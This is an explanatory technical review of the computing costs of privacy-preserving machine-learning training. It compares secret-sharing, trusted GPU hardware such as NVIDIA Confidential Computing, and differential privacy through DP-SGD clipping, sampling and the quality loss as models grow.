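|---|---|---|---|---|
| *POSEIDON* | Digit network, 55,000 parameters | 10 | 1 Gbit/s, 0.17 ms | 1.5 hours |
| Mihara | Digit network, 6,800 parameters | 1 | None during training | 49 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Adapter for a two-layer BERT | 1 | None during training | 651 s per batch of 16 |
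| Xie and colleagues | Adapter for RoBERTa-large | 2 and a dealer | 3 Gbit/s, 0.8 ms | 2.5 hours |
| Xie and colleagues | Adapter for RoBERTa-large | 2 and a dealer | 200 Mbit/s, 40 ms | 27.7 hours |

### Is it practical?

*Evaluating Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Critical Infrastructures* (2021) called training on secret shares impractical after finding it about 350 times slower than ordinary training on a processor. The slowdown may not matter for a small model, since a job that ordinarily takes ten seconds would still finish within an hour. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), three servers trained a small biomedical model in 20 minutes at 5 Gbit/s and 45 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, times that a research hospital could easily accept.

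*HE-OFT* (2026) makes the narrower claim that training under encryption is impractical for models such as RoBERTa-base. This still looks right for homomorphic encryption. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers, each as wide as the two in Zhang and colleagues' model, so a batch of 16 texts would take about 65 minutes at their speed. Five passes over 3,000 texts would take six weeks.

Xie and colleagues' results show that secret sharing can handle larger models, but only with little data. At their speed on the fast network, three passes over 10,000 short sentences would take 16 hours and 24 TB of traffic per server. Training a large model from scratch is far from practical. *CryptGPU* (2021) reported that private training took roughly 2,000 times as long as ordinary GPU training, which would turn one day into five and a half years. Newer systems are faster, but they would need to be hundreds of times faster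 to make such training practical.

Protecting against servers that cheat slows training further. In *Adam in Private* (2021), one pass over CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a large image model, took 12 hours on a local network assuming honest-but-curious servers and 45 hours with protection against cheating. On a slower network, the protected version took 15 days.

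## Training inside trusted hardware

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor trains on readable data inside an isolated area and encrypts only what leaves, so it doesn't need to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Several hospitals could therefore send encrypted records to one server and train a model on all of them without the server's owner seeing any. On recent GPU servers, this protection has made a training step take 11% to 48% longer, while software-only training on secret shares has taken hundreds or thousands of times as long as ordinary training.

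### What the hardware encrypts

In a GPU server, the CPUs run the operating system and issue commands, and the GPUs, usually eight of them, do most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA's version of a TEE, called Confidential Computing, starts with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts this machine's memory so that the server's owner cannot read it. The protection then extends to the GPUs, but it differs between the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell generation (B200 and B300):

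| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between CPU and GPU (PCIe) | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between GPUs (NVLink) | Readable | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Readable | Readable |

GPU memory holds readable data because the GPU has to compute on it. This memory sits inside the same sealed package as the processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the design does not defend against sophisticated physical attacks. It also does not defend against denial of service, so a server's owner can still stop a training run.

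The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's memory directly. Instead, the CPU encrypts the data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it from there. An authentication tag on each message reveals tampering. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 GB/s on this path for large transfers, compared with 51.6 GB/s on an unprotected link. The protected path is slower because only one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU.

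### What attestation adds

Encryption does little to protect data if the server runs a program that leaks it, so attestation lets data owners check the program before they send anything. NVIDIA fuses a private key into each GPU during manufacture. When the server starts, the GPU signs a report on its identity, firmware and settings, and the CPU signs a fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine. A verifier compares both with known-good values. If they match, the data owners release the keys that decrypt their records.

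Attestation proves which program is running, but not that it is harmless. A program that copied patient records into its output would pass, so the hospitals have to inspect the code or rely on someone who has. They can't do the same for most of the GPU's own software. NVIDIA keeps much of the system closed, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works from patents and intercepted messages.

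In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, Asad and Grunseid describe attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. Attestation should therefore add little time to a training run that lasts days, although they did not time it.

### Counting encryptions in a ring

GPUs that train together must repeatedly sum their gradients, and when the links between them are encrypted, every transfer needs cryptographic work at both ends. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted these operations for the ring all-reduce, in which each GPU passes chunks of its gradient to its neighbour.

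Suppose four GPUs each split their gradient into four chunks. A chunk makes three hops while each GPU adds its own numbers, then three more to carry the finished sum to the other GPUs. At every hop, the sender encrypts the chunk and the receiver decrypts it. Even a GPU that only forwards a finished sum must decrypt and re-encrypt it, because each pair of neighbours shares a different key. One chunk therefore needs 6 encryptions and 6 decryptions, and four chunks need 48 operations in total, or 12 per GPU.

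In general, each GPU encrypts once and decrypts once in each of the ring's 2(n − 1) steps, which makes 4(n − 1) operations. Training software also splits the gradient into batches called buckets and starts an all-reduce as soon as each bucket is full, so that communication overlaps with computation. With k all-reduces per training step, each GPU performs

**4 × k × (n − 1) operations**

ResNet-50, an image model, needs 5 all-reduces per step, so the count on four GPUs is 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, needs 142, so its count is 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 on four GPUs and would be 3,976 on eight.

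Going from two GPUs to four triples the number of operations but halves the size of each chunk, so each GPU encrypts and decrypts only 1.5 times as much data. In Lee and colleagues' test, the time spent on protection roughly tripled, so most of that time was a fixed overhead per operation.

### A simulated slowdown of 42 times

When Lee and colleagues ran their tests, NVIDIA had not released drivers that supported this kind of protected training across several GPUs, so they wrote their own GPU programs to do the encryption and authentication that the driver would have done. Each GPU held a full copy of the model, and the researchers compared this setup with the same training without encryption.

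On four GPUs, a training step took 3.3 times as long for ResNet-50 and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. The average over six models was 8.68 times. This must be a geometric mean or something similar, because the two GPT-2 models alone would bring an ordinary average above 14. On eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times, and a GPT-2 XL step took 81.8 times as long.

Larger buckets removed most of the overhead. The researchers measured the cost of each transfer for GPT-2 XL on two GPUs, relative to the default:

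| Size of each transfer | Transfers per step | Cost per transfer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MB | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

With 430 MB buckets, the total is a tenth of what it is at the default size. Beyond 430 MB, each transfer takes longer, but the number of transfers hardly falls. Lee and colleagues report a remaining slowdown of 3.03 times on four GPUs. They also report that the larger buckets made protected training 7.31 times as fast, which would leave a slowdown of 5.7 times. The two reported figures therefore seem to use different baselines.

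Running times for the encryption programs agreed with those on a real H100 TEE to within 16% for the image models and about 1% for the language models. This comparison used a single GPU, so it could not check the encryption between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown. No Hopper product matches the simulated design, because NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted.

### Measurements on real hardware

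Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in dedicated circuits at close to full speed, according to an answer to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum. A user there later confirmed that eight B200s worked together with a newer driver.

Asad and Grunseid trained models on eight B200s in one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors. They ran each job with protection on and off, using the same machine and disks. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports similar paired runs on eight H200s and eight B300s. Verma and Drean fine-tuned existing models, either by updating every parameter or by training small LoRA adapters. The table gives their reported throughput losses as time ratios. For example, a 32.3% loss means the same work takes 1/0.677, or 1.48, times as long.

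| Test | Model | GPUs | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion parameters, bf16 | 8 B200 | 1.13 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion parameters, FP8 | 8 B200 | 1.24 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 8 B200 | 1.11 |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, all parameters | 8 H200 | 1.22 |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200 | 1.48 |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, all parameters | 8 B300 | 1.27 |
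| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300 | 1.42 |

The bf16 format stores numbers in 16 bits, and FP8 stores them in 8. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks.

Protection reserves 700 MB of the roughly 183 GB of memory on a B200. It does not increase power draw, which sometimes falls because the GPUs spend more time waiting.

### Where the remaining time goes

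The arithmetic inside a GPU runs at nearly full speed, so the delays arise when the GPU communicates with something else. One delay comes from launching kernels, which are small GPU programs such as a single matrix multiplication. On one B200, Asad and Grunseid found that a launch took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without. With eight GPUs, a protected launch took about 31 microseconds.

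Software can record a long sequence of kernels and launch it with one command. In a synthetic test of text generation with 181 kernel launches per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the whole step ran from a recording, the ratio fell to 1.04.

Launches may also explain why LoRA slows down more than full fine-tuning. LoRA reduces the arithmetic but needs much of the same coordination in every step, so the fixed delays make up a larger share of its training time. A group of hospitals that picks LoRA to reduce computing will therefore still save, but less than it would without protection.

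Asad and Grunseid's bandwidth measurements can't account for all of the training overhead, which they attribute entirely to encrypted traffic between GPUs. On four B200s, encryption reduced the speed of an all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB/s, which makes the same transfer take 19% longer. This slowdown would explain the 13% increase in bf16 step time only if such transfers filled about 70% of the unprotected step. It couldn't explain the 24% increase for FP8 even if the GPUs did nothing but communicate.

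Fixed delays probably make up the difference. In the same tests, a small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Verma and Drean measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on B300s and 9 to 13 on H200s, even though the H200s do not encrypt NVLink. They conclude that most of this delay comes from preparing each exchange, not from encrypting it.

Confidential Computing also gives the GPUs in Blackwell servers more work. The switch that connects them can normally add up gradients, but in this mode it is outside the trusted area and receives only encrypted data, so the GPUs have to do the additions themselves, in a ring or a tree.

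Asad and Grunseid's explanation for the FP8 result also looks incomplete. They argue that FP8 shortens the arithmetic but not the communication, so encryption affects a larger share of a shorter step. But in their test, the unprotected FP8 step took slightly longer than the bf16 step (14.5 seconds against 13.95). FP8 needs extra operations to rescale numbers, and launching them may have contributed, though nobody has tested this.

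### Why 42 times became 13%

Lee and colleagues ran their encryption programs on the same GPU cores that did the training. Authentication was especially slow because each step of the calculation depends on the result of the previous one. Lee and colleagues split the calculation into parallel chains to speed it up, but dedicated circuits leave the GPU cores free for training.

The slowdown also depends heavily on batch size. GPT-2 XL left so little free memory that each GPU trained on one example at a time, and each step's computation was short. The gradient is the same size however many examples are in the batch, so encrypting it takes the same amount of work. If each GPU had processed enough examples to make the unprotected step 40 times as long, the same encryption would have roughly doubled the step time instead of multiplying it by 41.6.

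The two studies also divided the work differently. Lee and colleagues gave every GPU a full copy of the model. For the 41-billion-parameter model, Asad and Grunseid used tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every layer and the GPUs combine their intermediate results. This traffic grows with batch size, so larger batches do not reduce its share of training time in the same way.

The slowdown from protection can depend heavily on how training is split across GPUs. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL with fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only a share of the parameters and fetches the rest when it needs them. This reduced the number of exchanges per step from 142 to five, and protection added 21% to training time on two GPUs, even with the slow simulated encryption.

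No study has changed only one of these factors at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. For a current Blackwell server, the real measurements are the better guide. The simulation is still useful as a warning about small batches and frequent exchanges.

### How independent the figures are

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil. Both companies work in confidential computing and benefit if customers think the overhead is low. Tinfoil still published performance losses of up to a third, which makes its figures more believable. Its training results come from one run per setting, usually of 80 to 100 measured steps. Asad and Grunseid report no repeat training runs, and outsiders cannot easily test their in-house models.

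Research outside these companies mostly covers running finished models on one GPU:

- Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4–8% lower throughput on an H100.
- *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.
- Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, kept swapping models in and out of an H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, because every new model had to cross the encrypted link.

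The swapping test is a poor guide to training because training normally loads the model only once. None of these tests involves traffic between GPUs, so they cannot confirm the 11–13% figures. NVIDIA reports throughput losses of 1–7.5% on B300s, also for running models rather than training them.

Different software versions make comparisons even harder. Asad and Grunseid lost 34–39% of throughput when they ran an 8-billion-parameter model with standard serving software on one B200. With patched software and a 72-billion-parameter model, the loss was close to zero in most tests. The larger model may account for part of the improvement, but the patch also removed a bottleneck by letting the program that schedules the GPU's work continue without waiting for each result to arrive.

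### Training without a trusted GPU

Many older GPUs have no TEE. Training entirely inside a CPU's TEE is possible but slow. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that it took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary GPU training on language tasks, and about 20 times as long on CIFAR-10 images. In both cases, the training included differential privacy. Most of the slowdown comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. When Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on one CPU, using its TEE reduced throughput by about 10% or less.

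Ge and colleagues propose a faster arrangement in which untrusted GPUs compute the gradients. The CPU's TEE adds the noise for differential privacy and recomputes a random sample of the GPUs' work to detect tampering. On language tasks, this takes 4.4–14.9% longer than ordinary GPU training with differential privacy. A company that is allowed to see the data could use this method to prove to a regulator that it added the promised noise. Hospitals could not use it to hide records from the server's owner, because the GPUs work on readable data.

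### Training across several servers

All of these multi-GPU tests used a single server. Larger jobs need several servers, whose network cards normally read and write GPU memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential Computing blocks this, so the data has to go from the GPU through a bounce buffer to the CPU, across the network to another CPU, and through another bounce buffer to the receiving GPU.

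The gradient of GPT-2 XL takes up about 6 GB, so each GPU in a large ring sends almost 12 GB. Moving this out of the GPU at 10 GB/s takes 1.2 seconds, while a 400 Gbit/s network card with direct access to the GPU could send it in about a quarter of a second. This rough estimate leaves out network encryption and the fixed delay of each transfer, so the true gap may be larger. It could also be smaller if the GPUs in each server first combine their gradients.

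Asad and Grunseid, Lee and colleagues, and Verma and Drean did not measure training across servers. The extra time would matter most in a data centre, where machines exchange gradients after every step. It would matter little for hospitals that each train inside their own TEE and exchange updates once every 100 steps.

A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU and the network card join the virtual machine's trusted area directly, with encryption built into the link. This would remove the bounce buffers, but the processors, GPUs, drivers and any switches between them must all support it. Asad and Grunseid write that this support was not yet shipping for their system. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises performance comparable to unencrypted models with its newer Rubin generation, but this is a vendor's claim rather than a training measurement.

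### What the operator can still observe

A TEE hides the contents of memory and messages, but other information can leak. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, studied such leaks in Google's own TEE-based federated system. An insider could see the length and timing of encrypted messages between machines, and how much memory each machine uses. All of these can depend on the data, and differential privacy applied only to the published result doesn't cover them, so an insider could learn more than the privacy budget allows.

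Google researchers hide message lengths by adding a random amount of padding. In their tests on grouped totals, the relative overhead halved each time the number of groups doubled, so it is small for large results. They also propose randomising when a program requests more memory. Leaks through timing and memory access patterns remain open problems.

Researchers also keep finding flaws in the processors themselves. Gu and colleagues list several in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, and fixing them requires firmware updates. Data owners should therefore use attestation to reject servers with outdated firmware, and repeat the check as new flaws are found. NVIDIA disables the GPU's detailed performance counters in protected mode because they can leak information. Without these counters, engineers have a harder time finding which operations are slowing down a training run.

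## Differential privacy: the time and memory spent on clipping

Unlike encryption and trusted hardware, differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals. The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits how much each example can contribute to a training step, which is called clipping, and then adds noise. Clipping takes longer than adding noise, which is quick, because the software has to measure each example's gradient separately. In published tests, training took 1.04 to 8 times as long with DP-SGD as without it, depending on the model and the software.

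### One step of DP-SGD

Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, set out the algorithm. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient of each example.
3. Clip the gradients, which means scaling down any gradient longer than a limit C until its length is C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise to every number in the sum, with a standard deviation of C times the noise multiplier.
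6. Divide by the intended batch size and use the result to update the model.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the batch has two examples, and both C and the noise multiplier are 1:

| | First parameter | Second parameter | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of example A | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| A after clipping | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gradient of example B (short enough already) | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Sum of clipped gradients | 0.9 | 0.4 | |
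| Random noise | −0.7 | 1.1 | |
| Noisy sum | 0.2 | 1.5 | |
| Noisy average | 0.1 | 0.75 | |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change by −0.01 and −0.075. Ordinary training would have used the plain average, (1.65, 1.8), which comes almost entirely from example A. The noise distorts the private step badly because the batch has only two examples. With 1,000 examples, the same noise would change each number in the average by only about 0.001.

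Federated systems often clip a client's whole update instead. This is much cheaper, because each update already exists separately.

### Why separate gradients take so much memory

Most of a neural network's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights. One example's gradient for such a layer comes from multiplying every number in one short list by every number in another. The first list holds the layer's inputs, called activations, and the second holds the error signals, which measure how the loss would change with each output. In ordinary training, the GPU does these multiplications and sums the results for the whole batch in one matrix multiplication, so it never stores each example's gradient separately.

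If DP-SGD stores a separate gradient for every example in a batch, it must hold one value per trained parameter for each example. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, one gradient takes 4 GB and a batch of 32 takes 128 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. PyTorch's *Enabling Fast Gradient Clipping and Ghost Clipping in Opacus* reports a test on a two-layer network with a batch of 32. Computing gradients added 62.5 MB of memory in ordinary training, the size of one gradient, and 3,663 MB in DP-SGD.

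Processing one example at a time saves memory but wastes the GPU's ability to work in parallel. Lee and Kifer wrote in *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2021) that private training often took orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training. The PyTorch library *Opacus* (2021) sped up private training with vectorised computation, which computes all the per-example gradients at once but must store them.

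Gradient accumulation reduces memory use by splitting a large batch into smaller pieces. The GPU clips and sums the gradients of one piece, keeps only the sum, and moves on to the next. The model still gets one update per full batch.

### Finding the lengths without storing the gradients

Clipping requires only the length of each example's gradient. Given these lengths, the software can multiply each example's loss by the factor that would shrink its gradient to the limit. An ordinary backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients, then gives the sum of the clipped gradients.

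Fast gradient clipping uses an extra backward pass to find the length of each example's gradient. It forms the separate gradients for one layer, records their lengths and discards them before moving to the next layer. In linear layers, ghost clipping finds the lengths without forming the gradients. If an example has activation vector (3, 4) and error vector (1, 2, 2), its gradient has six entries: 3, 6, 6, 4, 8 and 8. Their squares add up to 225, so the gradient's length is 15. Ghost clipping gets the same result by multiplying the lengths of the two vectors, 5 and 3. For a layer with 5,120 inputs and 2,560 outputs, it uses 7,680 numbers per example instead of 13.1 million.

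PyTorch tested these methods by training 7.6 million parameters in the last layers of BERT on a P100 graphics card with 16 GB of memory. At a batch size of 128, ordinary training used 1.04 GB, ghost clipping used 1.32 GB, and DP-SGD with stored gradients used 4.55 GB. At a batch size of 1,024, DP-SGD with stored gradients needed more memory than the card had. Ghost clipping and ordinary training each used 12.7 GB, but ghost clipping took 5 seconds per step and ordinary training took 4.2.

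The second backward pass can require much more computation when a larger share of the model is trained. The Book-Keeping method needs only one backward pass, and *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes it as almost as fast and memory-efficient as ordinary training.

*Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out that ghost clipping also assumes each layer has its own weights. Many language models use the same matrix to embed input words and to predict output words. Suppose each use contributes a gradient of (3, 4). The true gradient is the sum, (6, 8), which has length 10, but treating the uses as separate layers gives a length of √(25 + 25), or about 7.1. The software would then clip too little and break the privacy guarantee.

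### Long texts

With text, a layer processes many tokens (words or parts of words) per example, and the example's gradient is the sum of the tokens' contributions. Ghost clipping therefore has to compare every pair of tokens. For T tokens and a p × d layer, it stores 2T² numbers per example, while fast gradient clipping stores pd (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*).

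The largest linear layers tested in Llama 3.2 1B have 8,192 × 2,048 weights, so one example's gradient for such a layer has 16.8 million numbers. Ghost clipping needs 2.1 million numbers for a sequence of 1,024 tokens but 33.6 million for 4,096 tokens, twice as many as the gradient.

Ullah and colleagues instead estimate each gradient's length from 32 random projections. At 4,096 tokens, this cut peak memory for the largest layer by 39% compared with fast gradient clipping. The memory used to calculate the lengths fell by 99%, but the activations and error signals still take up space. These measurements cover individual layers, so they don't show how much memory the method would save in a whole training run.

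An estimate that is too low lets a gradient exceed the limit, so the method needs slightly more noise. At ε = 0.7, the noise multiplier rose from 4.07 to 4.35. At ε = 9, accuracy in classifying BBC news articles was 96.4%, compared with 96.3% for standard DP-SGD.

### Clipping layer by layer

If each layer has its own clipping limit, the software can clip that layer's gradients without waiting for the lengths of the other layers' gradients. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate gradients, clip them and add noise in one pass, which moves less data in and out of the GPU's main memory.

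However, setting a separate limit for each layer changes the algorithm. If 24 layers each have a limit of 1, one example's total contribution can reach √24, or about 4.9, so training needs either more noise or tighter limits. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which separate limits gave accuracy comparable to that from clipping the whole gradient.

They compared four implementations on A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory, using batches of four texts with 1,024 tokens each. All four clipped by layer. Each cell gives the time ratio to ordinary training, with the memory ratio in brackets:

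| Model | Opacus | Ghost clipping | Book-Keeping | FlashDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 1.49 (1.35) | 2.54 (0.94) | 1.61 (1.10) | 1.39 (1.00) |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million | 1.58 (1.19) | 1.75 (0.93) | 1.49 (1.12) | 1.26 (1.00) |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million | Out of memory | 1.52 (0.93) | 1.43 (1.00) | 1.19 (1.00) |

On four A100s, FlashDP trained Llama-13B at 90% of the ordinary speed, a time ratio of 1.11.

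Ghost clipping did poorly on the smallest model because the texts were long relative to the width of its layers. By Ullah and colleagues' formulas, computing the gradient norms takes T(p + d)/(pd) times as much arithmetic as forming the gradients, where T is the text length and p and d are the layer's dimensions. This ratio is 1.7 for the 768 × 3,072 layers in GPT-2 small and about 1 for the wider layers in GPT-2 large.

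Image models divide a picture into fewer tokens, so ghost clipping suits them better. *Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (Rodriguez Beltran et al., 2024) reports that efficient methods such as ghost clipping roughly halved the overhead of Opacus. The largest batch that fit on an A100 was 268 images without differential privacy, 257 with ghost clipping and 35 with Opacus.

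### Model size

The overhead ratio can rise or fall as models grow. In Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 tests, it fell with size for most methods. In Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues' tests of Opacus on one A100, it rose from 2.6 to 3.2 as vision transformers grew, and ranged from 4 to 8 for ResNets, an older type of image model. In the same tests, TF32, a faster number format, helped ordinary training more as the models grew, but helped private training less once they passed a medium size.

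McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained BERT models of seven sizes on Google's TPUv3 chips. Each core processed 573 texts per second for the model with 4.5 million parameters, 54 for 110 million, 17.8 for 335 million and 6.1 for 729 million. The paper gives no speeds for training without differential privacy, so the overhead can't be calculated from these figures. Speed fell roughly in proportion to model size, as it would in ordinary training. From 29 million to 335 million parameters, texts per second multiplied by parameter count stayed nearly constant. Clipping therefore did not take up a rapidly growing share of the time, at least on this hardware.

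The time that clipping adds can depend more on the number of trained parameters than on the size of the model. PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* reports a test in which eight A100s trained LoRA adapters with 6.8 million parameters for the language model Llama-3 8B, on texts of up to 512 tokens. Ordinary training processed 18,311 tokens per second. DP-SGD processed 17,530 with stored gradients and 11,602 with ghost clipping, so it took 1.04 and 1.58 times as long as ordinary training, respectively.

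Storing the gradients took little memory because each GPU had only four examples, whose adapter gradients take up about 110 MB. Ghost clipping therefore saved little memory, and it still required a second backward pass through the 8-billion-parameter model. For adapters, the older method of storing the gradients seems better.

### Number of GPUs

Each GPU can clip its own examples and share only the sum, so DP-SGD does not have to send more data between GPUs than ordinary training. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues trained a medium-sized vision transformer on up to 80 V100 GPUs, with four in each server. At 80 GPUs, private training with Opacus reached 69% of the speed that perfect scaling would give, and ordinary training reached 53%. The network slowed ordinary training more because the GPUs finished their calculations sooner and exchanged gradients more often. At these rates, if private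 training were 3 times slower than ordinary training on one GPU, it would be about 2.3 times slower on 80.

Large models may not fit on a GPU even with ghost clipping. In a PyTorch test that trained 7.5 billion parameters of Llama-3 8B, GPUs that each held a full copy of the model ran out of memory with a single example. Splitting the model across eight A100s made training possible, at 6,442 tokens per second, but there was no non-private run for comparison. Gradient accumulation adds communication in this setup because the current software synchronises gradients 2k times for a batch split into k pieces, when once would be enough.

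### What proper random sampling costs

The usual privacy calculation assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example has the same independent chance of entering each batch. An attacker then cannot know which steps used a given person's data, so less noise gives the same guarantee.

Batch sizes vary as a result. If each of 50,000 examples has a 1% chance of selection, the average batch has 500 examples, with a standard deviation of about 22. Software such as JAX compiles a program for one batch size and has to recompile when the size changes, and Google's TPUs require fixed sizes.

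Truncated Poisson sampling solves this by setting a maximum batch size. The software fills smaller batches with dummy examples that have no effect and randomly drops examples from larger ones. Chua and colleagues adjust the privacy calculation for the rare batches that exceed the maximum. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues used a similar method in a JAX program, which avoided recompiling and was faster than any other private implementation they tested.

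Padding wastes a smaller share of computation as batches grow. *VaultGemma* (2025), which describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, reports padding of less than 2%. Training used 2,048 chips, each processing four sequences at a time, 64 times per update, so each update had room for 524,288 sequences. The average batch had 517,989, which left about 1.2% of the places empty. That margin is nearly nine standard deviations of the batch size. With an average batch of 500, a margin of as many standard deviations would leave 28% of the places empty.

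Most training software instead shuffles the data and works through it in order, which keeps every batch the same size. Developers have commonly trained this way but reported the ε for Poisson sampling. Chua and colleagues showed that the true privacy loss can be much higher than the reported ε, especially when the noise multiplier is small.

VaultGemma's settings show how much a privacy guarantee can depend on random sampling. Its ε is 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a noise multiplier of only 0.61. If the batches were fixed in advance, Chua and colleagues' formula would give an ε of about 11 after one pass over the data. The ε for shuffling falls between those for fixed batches and Poisson sampling.

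Chua and colleagues found that shuffling and Poisson sampling produced similarly good models with the same amount of noise. At the same ε, shuffling did worse at strict privacy levels, even though their estimates favoured it. Padding adds little computation for large batches, so shuffling saves little time there. Shuffling can also make the reported privacy guarantee wrong.

### The added computation of larger batches

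All these time ratios compare private and ordinary training on the same number of examples. Private training usually needs far larger batches, so that each step's noise is spread over more examples.

In ordinary training, a model usually needs fewer updates when the batch is larger, so total computation changes little until the batches become very large. McKenna and colleagues note that this trade-off does not hold under differential privacy. If clipping makes each example take 1.5 times as long and the batch grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the same number of updates takes 150 times as much computation, which better clipping software could reduce to 100 times at best.

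Gradient accumulation lets large batches fit in memory but does not reduce the work. In the Llama-3 adapter test, PyTorch processed a batch of 256 texts in eight pieces per update. The GPUs ran at about the same speed as with a batch of 32, so each update took 7.3 seconds instead of 0.9.

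## Differential privacy: the loss in model quality as models grow

Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise in private training but never remove it. The loss in quality depends on the model's size, the amount of data, the privacy budget and the computing power. Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters, appears to be the largest openly released language model pretrained with differential privacy. It scores 3 to 29 percentage points below a non-private model of the same size, although it processed about 27 times as much text.

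### Why more parameters mean more noise

DP-SGD adds separate random noise to every number in the gradient. If the gradient has d numbers and the noise in each has standard deviation s, the total length of the noise is about s√d. A model with 100 times as many parameters therefore gets noise about ten times as long, but clipping still limits the average gradient to the same length, C.

This table gives the length of the noise divided by the clipping limit, for a noise multiplier of 1:

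| Parameters | Batch of 1,000 | Batch of 100,000 | Batch of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 million | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |

Gradients from different examples point in different directions, so their average is usually well below the limit, and these figures understate the noise relative to the signal.

Long noise slows training because it forces the model to take smaller steps. In a simple case where the loss curves equally in every direction, and with the best possible learning rate, a noisy step makes

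**S² / (S² + N²)**

times as much progress as a noiseless one, where S is the length of the gradient and N the length of the noise. If the two are equally long, progress halves. If the noise is three times as long, progress falls to a tenth. Real networks often do better than this, because changes in many directions barely affect the loss.

In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) analysed each layer and found that when noise dominates, the usual rule for adapting learning rates to wider networks makes the signal's share of each update shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the width. In a network four times as wide, the signal changes the weights half as much per step. They propose tuning the learning rate on a small model with the same ratio of noise to signal as the large one. This avoids tuning runs on the large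 model but does not reduce its noise.

Training can still work when the noise is longer than the signal in any one step, because noise from different steps partly cancels. If the gradient kept the same direction for 10,000 steps, the total signal would be 10,000 times as long as the signal in one step, while the total noise would be only about 100 times as long as the noise in one step.

### What larger batches achieve

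The noise-batch ratio is the noise multiplier divided by the number of examples in the batch. McKenna and colleagues use it to predict how well a model learns. The model's privacy depends mainly on the noise multiplier. With a multiplier of 1, raising the batch size from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the ratio from 0.001 to 0.00001, but each step takes 100 times as much computation.

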